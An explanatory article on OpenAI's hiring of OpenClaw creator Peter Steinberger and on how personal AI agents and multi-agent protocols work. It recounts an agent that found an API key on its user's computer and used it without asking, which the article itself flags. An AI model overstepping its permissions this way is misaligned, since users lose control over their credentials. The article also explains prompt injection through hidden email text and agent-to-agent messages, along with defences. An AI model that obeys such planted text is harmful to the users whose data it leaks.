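# Sam Altman's multi-agent vision and OpenAI's hiring of OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger

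## Who is Peter Steinberger, and what is OpenClaw?

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that turns an AI language model into a personal assistant. It runs on the user's computer, takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can read email, manage a calendar, control a web browser and run other software. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version in November 2025. On 15 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger was joining the company and predicted that the future would be "extremely multi-agent".

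### An agent and its parts

Suppose a parent sends the message "Check the email from school and put the dates in my calendar." A language model cannot do this alone, because it only takes in and produces text and has no mailbox or calendar. But it can write a request, in a fixed format, to search the mailbox for messages from the school. Another program reads that request, runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes a request to create a calendar entry, and the exchange continues until the model writes an ordinary reply to the parent.

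Each operation the model can request in this way is a **tool**. The software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions is the **harness**. The model and harness together make an **agent**, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, using tools, to complete a task. A *personal* agent works for one person over time, with access to that person's accounts, files and messages.

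Most users pay for the model by the **token**, a unit of text that is often only part of a word. The parent's message is about a dozen tokens, but the bill also covers the email, the calendar, the standing instructions and the earlier conversation, and the harness resends much of this at every step. An agent's running costs therefore depend little on how much people type.

If the school sends its dates in an awkward format, the parent can add a **skill**, a folder of instructions that tells the agent how to do a particular kind of task. According to *Skills*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the instructions are in a file named SKILL.md. Users share skills through ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. The Australian research centre ADM+S found skills for organising files, scheduling appointments, trading on financial markets and automating the user's dating.

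An attacker could also exploit the school email. The model receives the parent's request and the email's text in the same input, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from text it is only supposed to read. A fake newsletter could include a line, in white type on a white background, telling the agent to forward the parent's recent messages to a stranger. This attack is called **prompt injection**, which means hiding instructions in text an agent reads so that the agent follows them. In the January 2026 post that introduced the name OpenClaw, Steinberger called it "still an industry-wide unsolved problem".

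### Steinberger before OpenClaw

Steinberger was born in 1986 and grew up in rural Austria. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger* (Roytburg, 2026) traces his interest in computers to a summer guest who showed him a PC when he was 14. He studied software engineering in Vienna and worked as an iPhone developer in Silicon Valley. Around 2010, after finding that PDFs displayed badly on the iPad, he began writing the software that became PSPDFKit, a component that other companies build into their apps to show and edit PDFs. He says it ended up on more than a billion devices.

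Steinberger ran PSPDFKit for about 13 years, by most accounts, and came to dislike the board meetings, disputes between founders and custom demands that came with being chief executive. "I couldn't get code out anymore," Roytburg quotes him as saying. He left, bought a one-way ticket to Madrid and stopped programming. The reported dates of his exit don't quite agree. Roytburg puts it in 2023, at a reported €100 million, but PSPDFKit took its first outside investment, $116 million, in October 2021, and a three-year break that ended in April 2025 would have started in 2022.

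A small project, a tool for analysing Twitter, brought him back. He discovered that AI models could now do much of the routine work of programming. In a February 2026 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he recalled wanting an AI personal assistant that same month. He loaded his WhatsApp history into an OpenAI model and asked it questions such as what made a particular friendship meaningful. The answers moved some of his friends to tears. He then dropped the idea because he assumed that all the large AI laboratories would build such an assistant. When they had not done so by November, "I just prompted it into existence," he told Fridman.

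### From Warelay to OpenClaw

Steinberger built the prototype in an hour. It passed WhatsApp messages to Claude Code, the coding agent made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and sent the answers back. He spent a few more hours adding image support, then used the program on a trip to Marrakesh to translate and find restaurants.

There he absent-mindedly sent it a voice message, which he had never built it to handle, and it answered. When he asked how, the agent listed its steps. It had received a file with no extension, inspected the first bytes and recognised an audio format. It converted the file with a program already on his computer. The speech-recognition software it would have used was not installed, so it used a key it found for OpenAI's online service to send the audio there for transcription. This is Steinberger's own account, but a good coding agent of the time could plausibly have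 taken these steps. The episode also shows that an agent with broad permissions can find a credential on its user's machine and use it without asking.

He published the code on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, short for WhatsApp relay. In early December it became Clawdis, a cross between a lobster's claw and the TARDIS, the time machine in *Doctor Who*. On 2 January 2026 he renamed it Clawdbot, after Clawd, the lobster persona he had given his own assistant. By then he had put that assistant in a public Discord chat room, where strangers could watch it work and try to hack it. It had no sandbox to separate it from the rest of his computer, only a written instruction to listen only to him. Interest grew quickly after that.

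"Clawd" sounds exactly like "Claude", the name of Anthropic's model. Steinberger says an Anthropic employee sent him a friendly email asking him to change the name quickly. He asked for two days, then received a second email saying the lawyers were getting uneasy. He gave Anthropic credit for writing to him first instead of sending a lawyer's letter. The complaint was plausible, since the program began as a way to reach Claude Code, and Clawdbot appears as "ClaudeBot" even in the published transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast.

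The name Moltbot, after the way lobsters shed their shells, came out of a 5 a.m. discussion with users on 27 January. To change the Twitter name, Steinberger had two browser windows open, one to give up the old name and one to claim it for a spare account. In the roughly five seconds between the clicks, somebody's script took it. On GitHub, where programmers publish and share code, he renamed his personal account by mistake and lost that name too within about half a minute. The hijackers used the accounts to promote cryptocurrencies and serve malware. Scammers also launched a fake coin called $CLAWD, which reached a market value of US$16 million, according to the ADM+S Centre. Steinberger told Fridman that he was close to tears and close to deleting the project.

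He disliked the new name. He planned the next one in secret, made up decoy names, and paid $10,000 for a Twitter business account to claim an unused handle. He also called Altman to ask whether OpenAI would accept the name "OpenClaw", about two weeks before Altman announced the hire. The final name took effect on 30 January. Steinberger said the trademark settlement required him to hand the old web addresses to Anthropic and barred him from redirecting visitors to the new site. He thought this was unsafe because people who reached a dead page would search for the program and might find a malicious copy.

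### How a message becomes an action

OpenClaw's basic design was already in place in February 2026, though its current documentation covers a more elaborate program. The Gateway, the central part of that design, is a single program that runs continuously on the user's machine and, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, holds the connections to all the chat apps. By default it accepts connections only from the same computer. With the user's approval, phones and other computers can connect and give the agent access to their cameras, screens or locations.

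With the steps as OpenClaw's *Agent loop* sets them out, the parent's request would travel like this:

1. The WhatsApp message reaches the Gateway, which matches it to an existing conversation and puts it in a queue. OpenClaw works through each conversation one run at a time, so that two requests do not interfere with each other.
2. The harness assembles the model's input: OpenClaw's basic instructions, the available skills, the user's memory files and the conversation so far.
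3. It sends all of this to the model, which usually runs on the servers of an outside company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.
4. The model requests a tool, in this case a search of the mailbox. The harness checks that the request has the right form, runs the tool and adds the result to the input.
5. The model reads the email and requests the next tool. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until it has nothing more to request.
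6. The model writes a reply. The Gateway delivers it through WhatsApp, and OpenClaw saves a record of the run.

By default, each attempt at the loop can run for up to 48 hours. The loop can also end without sending a message if the model outputs NO_REPLY, a special code that the harness intercepts. Steinberger added the code because an assistant that answers every message in a group chat soon becomes a nuisance.

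A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so OpenClaw's harness saves notes in text files and adds them to the model's input later. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, USER.md holds the user's preferences, MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and a dated file for each day holds working notes, which the agent can search. Before OpenClaw summarises a long conversation, the harness prompts the model to save anything important. Users can open, correct or delete these files. If MEMORY.md contains the line "ask before sending email", the model will probably comply, but nothing forces it to, and the documentation directs users to approval settings and sandboxing for hard limits.

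Steinberger advertised the arrangement as "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." The files and the Gateway do sit on the user's machine, but with an outside model, every step sends the relevant messages and notes to that model's provider.

Unlike a chatbot that waits for a question, OpenClaw can also start work by itself. Early versions did this through a "heartbeat". According to OpenClaw's older documentation, the harness prompted the model every 30 minutes by default to read a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md, which might include checking the inbox for urgent messages. If nothing needed attention, the model replied HEARTBEAT_OK and the harness discarded the reply. A heartbeat that included the full conversation history could use around 100,000 tokens, or nearly five million a day, mostly on checks that found nothing to do. Starting each check with a fresh conversation reduced this to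 between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per heartbeat. The project has since replaced heartbeats with ordinary scheduled jobs, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, though a new installation still sets up a "Proactive check" that runs every half hour.

Users choose which model OpenClaw runs on. At the time of the interview, people were using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, among others. Users can name backup models for the harness to try if the first one fails, and they can run a smaller model on their own hardware so that their text stays there. OpenClaw's *Models CLI* recommends the strongest recent model available and warns against older or weaker ones for agents that use tools or read untrusted text. New installations that connect to OpenAI now use GPT-6 Astra by default.

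Steinberger had not built a model, and few of OpenClaw's individual parts were new. When Fridman asked about its "magic", Steinberger said that rearranging existing things and adding a few ideas is sometimes enough. One of those ideas was to give the agent access to its own source code and documentation. A user who disliked something could ask the agent to change it, and the agent would edit the program it was running in. People who had never written software began sending in improvements this way. Steinberger called these contributions "prompt requests", a pun on "pull requests", the usual term for proposed changes to shared code. He admitted that their quality often showed the contributors' inexperience.

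### Growth, and what the stars count

GitHub users can mark a project with a star, and OpenClaw collected stars at a record rate. It had more than 100,000 when it took its final name at the end of January 2026, and its site had drawn 2 million visitors in one week. Roytburg reports 145,000 stars in early February. On 15 February, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) counted 196,000 stars and 10,000 commits (saved changes to the code) from 600 contributors, less than three months after the first commit. By 2 March, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars, and users had made 47,700 copies of the code to modify. Part of the attention came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January.

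Anyone with a GitHub account can star a project with one click, as a bookmark or a gesture of approval. A star does not show that the person installed the program, still used it a week later or had set it up safely. OpenClaw's star count probably overstates its use somewhat, because for a long time the only way to install the program was to download the code and build it, so everyone who was curious came to the page with the star button. Many of them could not have gone much further. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, a tutorial for beginners, still requires a computer that stays on, a paid account with a model provider and some comfort with typed commands.

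The commit count also calls for caution. Fridman credited Steinberger with 6,600 commits in January alone, more than 200 a day. If they all went into OpenClaw, he made roughly two-thirds of the 10,000 commits that Willison counted. He worked at that rate by running four to ten coding agents at once, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote most of the code.

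## What did Altman say, and why did OpenAI want Steinberger?

On Sunday 15 February 2026, Sam Altman announced on X that Steinberger, already a heavy user of OpenAI's Codex, was joining the company. In five sentences, he praised Steinberger, made two forecasts and gave two promises about OpenClaw, but he left out most of the details needed to hold him to them.

### Altman's five sentences

The table splits Altman's post into parts and adds a reasonable test for each, since Altman offered none. Gruber (2026) reproduced the full post on his technology blog.

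| Altman's words | Kind of statement | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| "joining OpenAI to drive the next generation of personal agents" | Announcement | OpenAI releases a personal agent that Steinberger helped to build |
| "a genius with a lot of amazing ideas" | Praise | No test is possible |
| "We expect this will quickly become core to our product offerings" | Forecast about OpenAI | Within about a year, OpenAI's main products depend on it |
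| "OpenClaw will live in a foundation as an open source project" | Commitment | A foundation runs the project, and the code stays free to use and change |
| "OpenAI will continue to support" the project | Commitment | OpenAI keeps giving money, tokens or staff time |
| "The future is going to be extremely multi-agent" | Forecast about the world | People give most of their agent work to several agents at once, not to one |

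The forecast about OpenAI's products is ambiguous because "this" could refer to several things. The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents* took it to mean Steinberger's work. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger is joining OpenAI*, took it to mean the ability of agents to work together. It could also mean personal agents in general. If OpenAI released a hugely popular assistant that did everything with a single agent, Altman would have been right on The Decoder's reading and wrong on O'Brien's. The grammar slightly favours O'Brien's reading, since Altman had just mentioned agents "interacting with each other", but neither reading is unreasonable.

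"Quickly" and "core" are also vague, because Altman gave no date and no measure, such as a share of users or revenue. He was predicting his own company's products, so the forecast was partly a statement of intent. OpenAI could meet it in a weak sense by releasing a feature and calling it core. A stricter test is whether many customers would miss the feature if OpenAI removed it. Nearly ten months passed between the post and early December 2026, which seems long enough to judge "quickly" in an industry that releases new models every few months.

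In a *multi-agent system*, several agents, each with its own instructions and working memory, exchange messages or divide a task. The forecast of an "extremely multi-agent" future is hard to prove wrong, because it has no deadline and any company running two agents together counts as an example. To be informative, it has to rule something out, most naturally a future in which one very capable agent does each job alone.

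Altman also did not say whose agents would interact. One person's agents might divide a job among themselves, a parent's agent might agree a meeting time with a teacher's, or a customer's agent might deal with an airline's. These arrangements differ technically, and even more in who has to trust whom. A reader commenting on *OpenClaw Developer Joins OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that collected the announcements, complained that Altman gave no unit of measurement for "very smart" and no example of "very useful things". The complaint is fair, although few chief executives would describe a design in a post welcoming a new colleague.

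The promises about OpenClaw are easier to check. Altman's word "continue" was accurate, because OpenAI was already giving Steinberger some tokens. But Altman named no amount or period, so a small contribution would satisfy his wording. He also didn't promise that the foundation would be independent. Steinberger called it "open, independent, and just getting started" on X, and *OpenAI hires OpenClaw founder as AI agent race intensifies* (2026) then attributed the claim of independence to Altman. Gruber expected little from the promise, writing that OpenClaw would remain "as open as the 'open' in OpenAI's own name", a dig at OpenAI for keeping its strongest models closed.

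Altman ended by calling support for open source important "as part of that", meaning the multi-agent future, but did not explain the connection. He may have been thinking of agents from different makers, which need some shared software or conventions to work together.

### Steinberger's announcement

Steinberger gave his own reasons for joining OpenAI on his website. His next mission was to build an agent that "even my mum can use" (quoted in Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). He thought this would take a much broader change, more thought about safety, and access to the newest models and research.

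OpenClaw was a long way from that. One of its maintainers had warned that it was too dangerous for people who could not use a command line. Mijares Torres mentions a user whose agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after he gave it access to iMessage. She also cites a researcher's phrase, the "lethal trifecta", for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An agent that read and answered email for Steinberger's mother would have all three. Simpler installation would not be enough, and might make things worse by bringing in people who couldn't judge the risk.

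Steinberger had some reason to think that people like her would want one. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast about a friend in Austria, not a programmer, for whom he had set up OpenClaw on Windows and bought a Claude subscription at roughly $100 a month. Within days the friend was building small tools and had moved up to the $200 plan. Anthropic then blocked the friend for using the subscription with OpenClaw, a decision Steinberger called short-sighted, and the friend switched to a $10 plan from the Chinese company MiniMax. Steinberger called the experience "a very early product validation", though it involved only one person, who had OpenClaw's creator to set it up for him.

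In his announcement, Steinberger wrote about bringing agents to everyone and described a single agent for his mother. He did not mention agents interacting with each other. The multi-agent emphasis in February was therefore Altman's own, or his account of what Steinberger had told him in private. The success of an agent like the one Steinberger described would not by itself show that Altman's forecast was right.

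Steinberger also explained why he was taking a job. "What I want is to change the world, not build a large company," he wrote. He agreed that OpenClaw could become a huge company, but the prospect bored him after PSPDFKit. More practically, he told Fridman that a company built on OpenClaw would probably sell a version for workplaces. If a volunteer then offered to add an audit log (a record of everything the agent has done) to the free version, Steinberger would have a commercial reason to refuse. Changing the licence to forbid commercial use would be difficult with so many contributors, and he wanted the program to stay free without conditions.

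He did not expect donations to pay for it either. He pointed to Tailwind, a widely used web design toolkit. He said the company cut 75% of its employees because coding agents used the toolkit and hardly anyone visited the website where it made its money.

### The date

Some sources date the announcement to 14 February. Mijares Torres clears up most of the confusion by dating Steinberger's website post to Saturday the 14th and Altman's X post to Sunday the 15th. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Hired the OpenClaw Guy* (2026) reproduces an X post from each man, both dated 15 February.

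Altman posted at 1:39 p.m. on Sunday in San Francisco, according to the post's ID number, in which X encodes the time of posting. The number appears in a link in the forum thread *OpenAI hires the "I ship code I don't read" guy*. It was already Monday in India when he posted, which presumably explains why *OpenAI ropes in OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger to lead personal agent push* (Padmanabhan, 2026) gives the date as the 16th.

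The Information, a technology news site, was still reporting "advanced discussions" before Altman and Steinberger confirmed the hire on X. Steinberger may therefore have dated his website post Saturday and published it a day later. Either way, Altman made his statements on 15 February.

### Meta's approach

OpenAI had competition for Steinberger. Less than a week before the announcement, he told Fridman that every big venture capital firm had contacted him and that he was talking to all the large labs. Meta and OpenAI interested him most. His condition for both was that OpenClaw stay open source. He suggested an arrangement like the one between Chromium and Chrome, in which Google develops Chromium as an open-source browser and adds its own parts to make Chrome.

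Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, contacted Steinberger on WhatsApp to arrange a call. Steinberger, who dislikes calendar entries, proposed talking immediately, but Zuckerberg asked for ten minutes to finish some coding. They argued for about ten minutes over whether Claude Code or Codex was better. According to Steinberger, Zuckerberg and a colleague spent most of a week using OpenClaw and sent him praise, complaints and requests for changes. He took this as a sign that they cared about the product, and said he "didn't get the same on the OpenAI side".

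OpenAI also appealed to him because he had enjoyed his talks with Altman, whom he found thoughtful, and liked the unreleased work he had seen there. He joked that he was Codex's biggest unpaid promoter. OpenAI also "lured" him with tokens. A confidentiality agreement kept him from giving the number, but he hinted at very high speed by pointing to OpenAI's deal with Cerebras, which makes chips that run language models unusually fast. This was a substantial offer for someone who complained that his coding agents were too slow.

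His running costs probably mattered less. He told Fridman that he was losing between $10,000 and $20,000 a month on OpenClaw, while Roytburg puts the loss at up to $10,000. He lost money partly by choice, because he passed all the project's sponsorship on to the mostly unpaid programmers whose components OpenClaw uses. Most volunteers couldn't have sustained such losses, but the sale of PSPDFKit had made him rich. He called the losses "fine" and expected to reduce them.

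At OpenAI, Steinberger can use models at the company's expense. By October 2026 he claimed to have used $10 million of tokens in one month (Cawley, 2026, *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*). That is 500 to 1,000 times the monthly loss he reported in February. The comparison is rough because the February figure is a project's loss, while the $10 million is the price of an employee's use of his own employer's product, which may cost OpenAI much less to provide. Even so, hardly any independent programmer could afford to use that many tokens.

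### A hire, and what is known of the terms

Altman and Steinberger described Steinberger taking a job at OpenAI and OpenClaw moving to a foundation. Neither mentioned a sale. Fridman titled this part of the interview "Acquisition offers from OpenAI and Meta", and some later coverage also called it an acquisition, but an acquisition transfers ownership of a company or its property. OpenClaw's licence already allowed anyone to copy, change and sell the code, though Steinberger could still have sold the name or the web addresses.

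Cuofano (2026), in *OpenAI-OpenClaw Deal & the War for Personal Agents*, calls the deal an "acqui-hire", the industry's term for buying a company mainly to employ its staff. The term may fit the purpose, but OpenClaw was not a company with a staff. Its closest equivalent was the group of maintainers who helped Steinberger run the project. The Information reported that OpenAI was also trying to hire "a handful" of them, but Altman's announcement covered only Steinberger.

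Neither OpenAI nor Steinberger published his pay. Padmanabhan noted that OpenAI had not disclosed Steinberger's exact role or start date, or said whether his work would lead to new products or become part of ChatGPT. Altman used the word "drive" to describe the role, which might mean running a department or just contributing ideas. The job was full-time, and Steinberger said OpenAI had made strong commitments to let him spend time on OpenClaw as well, though he did not say how much.

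There is little reason to trust the reported sums. Cuofano writes that Meta and OpenAI "both offered billions" but gives no source. The figure may come from Fridman's interview with Steinberger, in which Fridman guessed that Steinberger could raise "hundreds of millions, billions" from investors if he founded a company. Heath (2026), in *How did Meta lose the ClawFather?*, describes two job offers and gives no figure for either. His unnamed sources told him that Meta offered more money but that Steinberger felt closer to OpenAI's "overall vibe and vision". This agrees with Steinberger's remark to Fridman that he was not doing this for the money, although both he and OpenAI have good reason to tell the story that way.

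### Why OpenAI wanted him

OpenAI could get OpenClaw's code without hiring Steinberger, but it had to hire him to get his time, and perhaps to get the goodwill of the people around the project.

The best evidence supports the reason Altman gave, Steinberger's ideas for products. The Information's two sources, both directly involved in the talks, likewise expected him to work on personal agents and other products. One or both may have spoken for OpenAI, so their account is not fully independent confirmation. Steinberger's record is better evidence, because he had built the assistant he once expected the large laboratories to build.

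Some readers of *OpenClaw Developer Joins OpenAI* were unimpressed, including one who thought any competitor of OpenAI could copy OpenClaw's functions in about a week. That may be true, but a product is much easier to copy once somebody has shown that people want it. Another reader credited Steinberger with the insight that a language model needs little software around it because it can build what is missing. This fits with how OpenClaw edits its own code.

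OpenAI also had a product that could use Steinberger's ideas. Reece (2026), in *OpenClaw and OpenAI*, pointed to ChatGPT Pulse, a feature that prepares updates for users before they ask. He called Pulse "a perfect fit", but said it was so expensive that hardly anyone knew about it. This was an outside developer's opinion, not an announced OpenAI plan.

OpenClaw's following probably added to Steinberger's appeal. In early March it overtook React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, as the most-starred software project on GitHub, excluding collections of links and similar projects. At ClawCon in San Francisco, people told Steinberger that they had not seen such excitement in a community since the early internet. He said that Meta and OpenAI both valued the way he had "got people excited about AI". OpenAI's interest in the other maintainers and its promise to support the project also suggest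 that it cared about OpenClaw's users. But hiring Steinberger did not guarantee OpenAI their business, because they choose their own models, and he intended the foundation to support even more companies' models. OpenAI could hope for goodwill and some extra customers, but it risked losing both if users decided that it had taken control of the project.

The evidence that OpenAI wanted to keep Steinberger away from Meta is circumstantial. Meta was trying to hire him, and The Information reported that Meta had made personal agents a priority and was competing hard with OpenAI for staff. A reader of *OpenClaw Developer Joins OpenAI* inferred that OpenAI wanted to stop a competitor from gaining control of the project. No one involved in the talks has confirmed this, and hiring Steinberger would have only partly achieved it, because Meta's engineers were as free as anyone else to use the code.

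Gizmodo suggested a broader motive, calling the hire "transparently" an attempt by OpenAI to "win back its mojo" now that agents and AI-written software were attracting more excitement than chatbots. By its account, people had come to see ChatGPT as something for casual conversation and Claude as the tool for serious coding and business automation. OpenClaw's original name had drawn still more attention to Claude. OpenAI had reason to want a prominent success in agents, but "transparently" overstates what Gizmodo could know about the company's thinking.

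It is also open to dispute whether OpenAI was behind. Reece thought it had "a lot of momentum recently with Codex", and Steinberger had argued for Codex over Claude Code in his call with Zuckerberg. If OpenAI was behind, it was more in reputation and personal assistants than in the quality of its coding agent.

A few readers went further and dismissed the whole affair as publicity. One suspected that OpenAI had planned it from the start, with Steinberger praising Codex in public before being rewarded for it. The known history makes this unlikely, since he built the first version on Claude Code, OpenAI's main competitor in coding, and was still weighing Meta's offer within a week of Altman's post. He told Fridman that the choice felt about as hard as some of his break-ups and that he would have loved the two companies to merge.

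## How do AI agents interact with one another?

Altman's phrase about agents "interacting with each other" could refer to three arrangements, and planning a dinner could involve all of them. Suppose Anna wants to have dinner with her friend Ben, and each of them has a personal agent. Anna's agent might start two helpers, one to look for restaurants and one to check her calendar. It might ask Ben's agent which evenings suit him. It might also search the internet for restaurants' agents that it has never dealt with. The helpers work only for Anna, Ben's agent works for her friend, and a restaurant's agent works for a business that wants to sell her a meal.

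| | One person's agents | Agents of different owners | Agents on an open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives instructions | Anna, through her main agent | Each owner, to their own agent | Each owner, with nobody in charge of the whole |
| What passes between agents | A task one way, a result the other | Questions, answers and offers | The same, plus advertisements and public posts |
| Where memory sits | In Anna's files, with a separate record for each agent | With each owner | With each owner, and in whatever the network publishes |
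| Who answers for the result | Anna | Each owner, for what their agent agreed to | The agent's owner, if anyone can identify them |

AI agents usually interact through ordinary text. One model writes a message, and a harness adds it to another model's input. According to Anthropic, one agent in Claude Code can send text to another but never its conversation history or files. Anything the first agent has learned but leaves out of the message is not passed on.

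### One person's agents

An **orchestrator** is an agent that splits a task, hands the parts to other agents and combines their results. A **subagent** is an agent that an orchestrator starts to do one part of the task. Both may run on the same model, but the subagent is separate because it has its own instructions and working memory.

If Anna's main agent reads 30 restaurant websites itself, their text fills up its input and leaves less room for everything else it has to keep track of. A subagent can read them instead and send back three names. This keeps the websites' text out of the main agent's input, but the main agent will not know that one kitchen closes at nine unless the subagent mentions it.

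Steinberger had already released a simple multi-agent system in OpenClaw about six weeks before Altman announced his hire. On 3 January, OpenClaw's documentation page *Session Tools* (2026) described tools for listing conversations, reading them and sending messages between them, according to the page's edit history. A tool for starting subagents followed three days later. OpenClaw calls each conversation a session and keeps a separate transcript for it. Subagents run in the background in their own sessions and report their results to the chat that requested them, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-Agents*.

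The program has since become much more elaborate. With the current tools, as OpenClaw's *Session tools* sets them out, the restaurant search would go like this:

1. Anna's main agent requests a subagent and writes it a task, such as finding three quiet restaurants near the station.
2. The harness opens a new session. It applies the main agent's restrictions on tools, along with limits on running time and on the number of subagents at work.
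3. The main agent carries on with something else, or ends its turn and waits.
4. The subagent finishes, and the harness delivers its result to the main agent once.
5. The main agent uses the result to answer Anna.

A subagent can start subagents of its own, and OpenClaw has settings for how deep this can go.

Sessions can also exchange messages as equals. If Anna keeps one session for work and another for her private life, the work session can ask the private one whether she is free on Thursday. By default it waits 30 seconds for an answer, and a later answer arrives as a new message. According to the April 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Session Tools*, the two agents could then keep replying to each other automatically for up to five turns. Now an agent must make a deliberate request to send each further message. The change presumably saves tokens by avoiding needless replies, such as thanks.

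The harness labels each of these messages as coming from another session, not from the user. Without the label, an agent that had read a malicious email could pass the email's instructions to a second agent, which might take them for Anna's. The label helps only if the model acts on it, so OpenClaw also has firmer controls. The user can set each session to send or receive messages always, never or only after asking. If a guest in a group chat starts a task, it keeps the guest's permissions even when it passes to a subagent.

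Even with these controls, an agent that can only send messages could write to one with far more access, and the second agent might follow its instructions or reveal private information. OpenClaw's documentation acknowledges this risk.

### Agents of different owners

When Anna's agent writes to Ben's, neither has authority over the other. Anna may have asked for somewhere cheap and Ben for somewhere quiet, and their agents have to find a place that suits both. Ben's agent also has information it should not share with Anna's, such as that he is busy on Wednesday because of a job interview. Even an honest friend's agent may send a message containing a prompt injection that it picked up elsewhere.

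OpenClaw now has a channel for this, called Reef. It appears to be newer than the hire, because its default screening model, GPT-5.6 Terra, is newer than the models people were using with OpenClaw in February. According to OpenClaw's *Reef*, a message from Anna's agent to Ben's passes through these stages:

1. The friends pair their agents. Ben creates a code that expires after 15 minutes and gives it to Anna by some other route. Before he approves her request, they compare a "safety fingerprint", which identifies her agent's encryption key.
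2. Anna's machine checks the outgoing message for passwords and other secrets. A separate AI model then judges whether it gives away anything else that it should not.
3. Her machine encrypts the message and sends it through a relay, whose operator can't read it.
4. Ben's machine decrypts it, and another check looks for hidden instructions. Doubtful messages wait for Ben to decide.
5. Ben's agent receives the message as untrusted text. Links in it stay inactive, and it does not trigger any tools automatically.

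Owners can add rules in ordinary language, for example that Ben's agent may discuss dates but never money with Anna's. They can also limit how often the agents reply automatically. The default is three automatic replies a day, which arranging a dinner could use up if the plan changes once. A looser setting for trusted friends allows up to 12 automatic events an hour.

The screening models can make mistakes, so Reef also relies on fixed checks, encryption keys and the limits on replies. Each machine keeps a log that is hard to alter without detection. If Ben's agent accepts Thursday when he meant Friday, the friends can at least check the logs to find out which agent made the mistake.

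The design page for OpenClaw's Reef labels the design experimental and gives its premise as "Trust does not transfer." Reef carries only text, and only between agents that have already paired. The four friends would need six pairings for all their agents to talk to one another directly. A restaurant would need to pair with every customer first, so Reef is a poor way to book a table somewhere new.

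### Finding a stranger's agent

On an open network, Anna's agent first has to find out which other agents exist and what they can do. Moltbook was an open network, but its agents mostly posted for anyone to read. Hiring a stranger's agent for a job takes more structure. Google designed the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, to provide that structure. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes the aim as a "common language" for agents that different developers had built with different software.

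A restaurant that uses A2A publishes an *agent card*, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a structured account of what an agent can do and how to reach it. The card sits at a standard address on the restaurant's website, according to AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, so other agents can find it. Anna's agent reads the card and requests a table for four on Thursday. If the restaurant's agent has to wait for a manager, for example, it can open a task with its own ID number, which Anna's agent can use to check on progress. If her agent loses the number, version 1.0 of the protocol lets it request a list of the tasks it has permission to see.

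Anyone can write a card offering a table by the window, so its trustworthiness depends on who published it. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that an unsigned card "is a suggestion". Version 1.0 added signed cards, which let Anna's agent check who issued the card and whether anyone has changed it, but not whether the restaurant honours its bookings.

Other developers have worked on how to identify the agents themselves. *Clawdentity* (2026), an internet standard proposed in the month OpenAI hired Steinberger, gives each agent a signed token that ties the agent to an encryption key, and keeps a public list of cancelled tokens. It also has agents pair before they trust each other, much as Reef does.

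### A2A and the Model Context Protocol

The **Model Context Protocol** (MCP) connects an agent to tools, data and applications. Anna's agent might use MCP to read her calendar and A2A to deal with the restaurant's agent. The calendar carries out a specific operation and returns the result, while the restaurant's agent receives a goal and chooses how to reach it, perhaps by looking at the floor plan, moving another booking or offering eight o'clock instead. Anna's agent sees the offer but not how the restaurant's agent arrived at it. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example, a planning agent hands a route to another company's agent, and the tools the second agent uses are "exactly what A2A does not describe".

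The restaurant may not need an agent. If customers only want to find a free table and book it, a booking tool that their agents can reach through MCP would be simpler and more predictable. An agent becomes useful when there is something to discuss, such as a large party, an allergy or a deposit.

Developers can also hide the difference between their own agents and other people's. Microsoft (2026) advertised that programmers using its tools could replace a local agent with a remote A2A agent without changing the program that calls it. This saves work but makes it easier to overlook that private information is now going to another company.

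Each protocol began at a single company and now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic and OpenAI are among its backers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026).

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it about a year later. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) reports that the latest large update, released on 28 July 2026, made MCP "stateless", meaning that a server no longer has to remember earlier requests to answer the next one. This makes it easier for companies to spread requests over many machines. The update also strengthened the checks on who is connecting. The Agentic AI Foundation lists 17,327 contributors to MCP and 3,688 contributing organisations. These figures may be too high, since the same list dates the project's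 first commit to 2019, five years before MCP's release.

A2A is newer. Google announced it on 9 April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June, naming Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as partners. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. After a year, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reported support from more than 150 organisations and use in production. That support makes A2A the most likely common standard, but it is weak evidence of how often agents with different owners deal with one another, because a company can also use A2A entirely among its own agents.

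Steinberger criticized MCP on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying "Every MCP would be better as a CLI." A CLI is a program that the agent runs by typing a command. He gave the example of a weather service. Through MCP, the model may have to read a full report, including temperature, rain and wind, to find one number. With a typed command, it can filter the report first and read only that number. He did credit MCP with pushing many companies to open their services to agents. His criticism was about tools, so it does not apply to A2A.

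### Arranging the dinner

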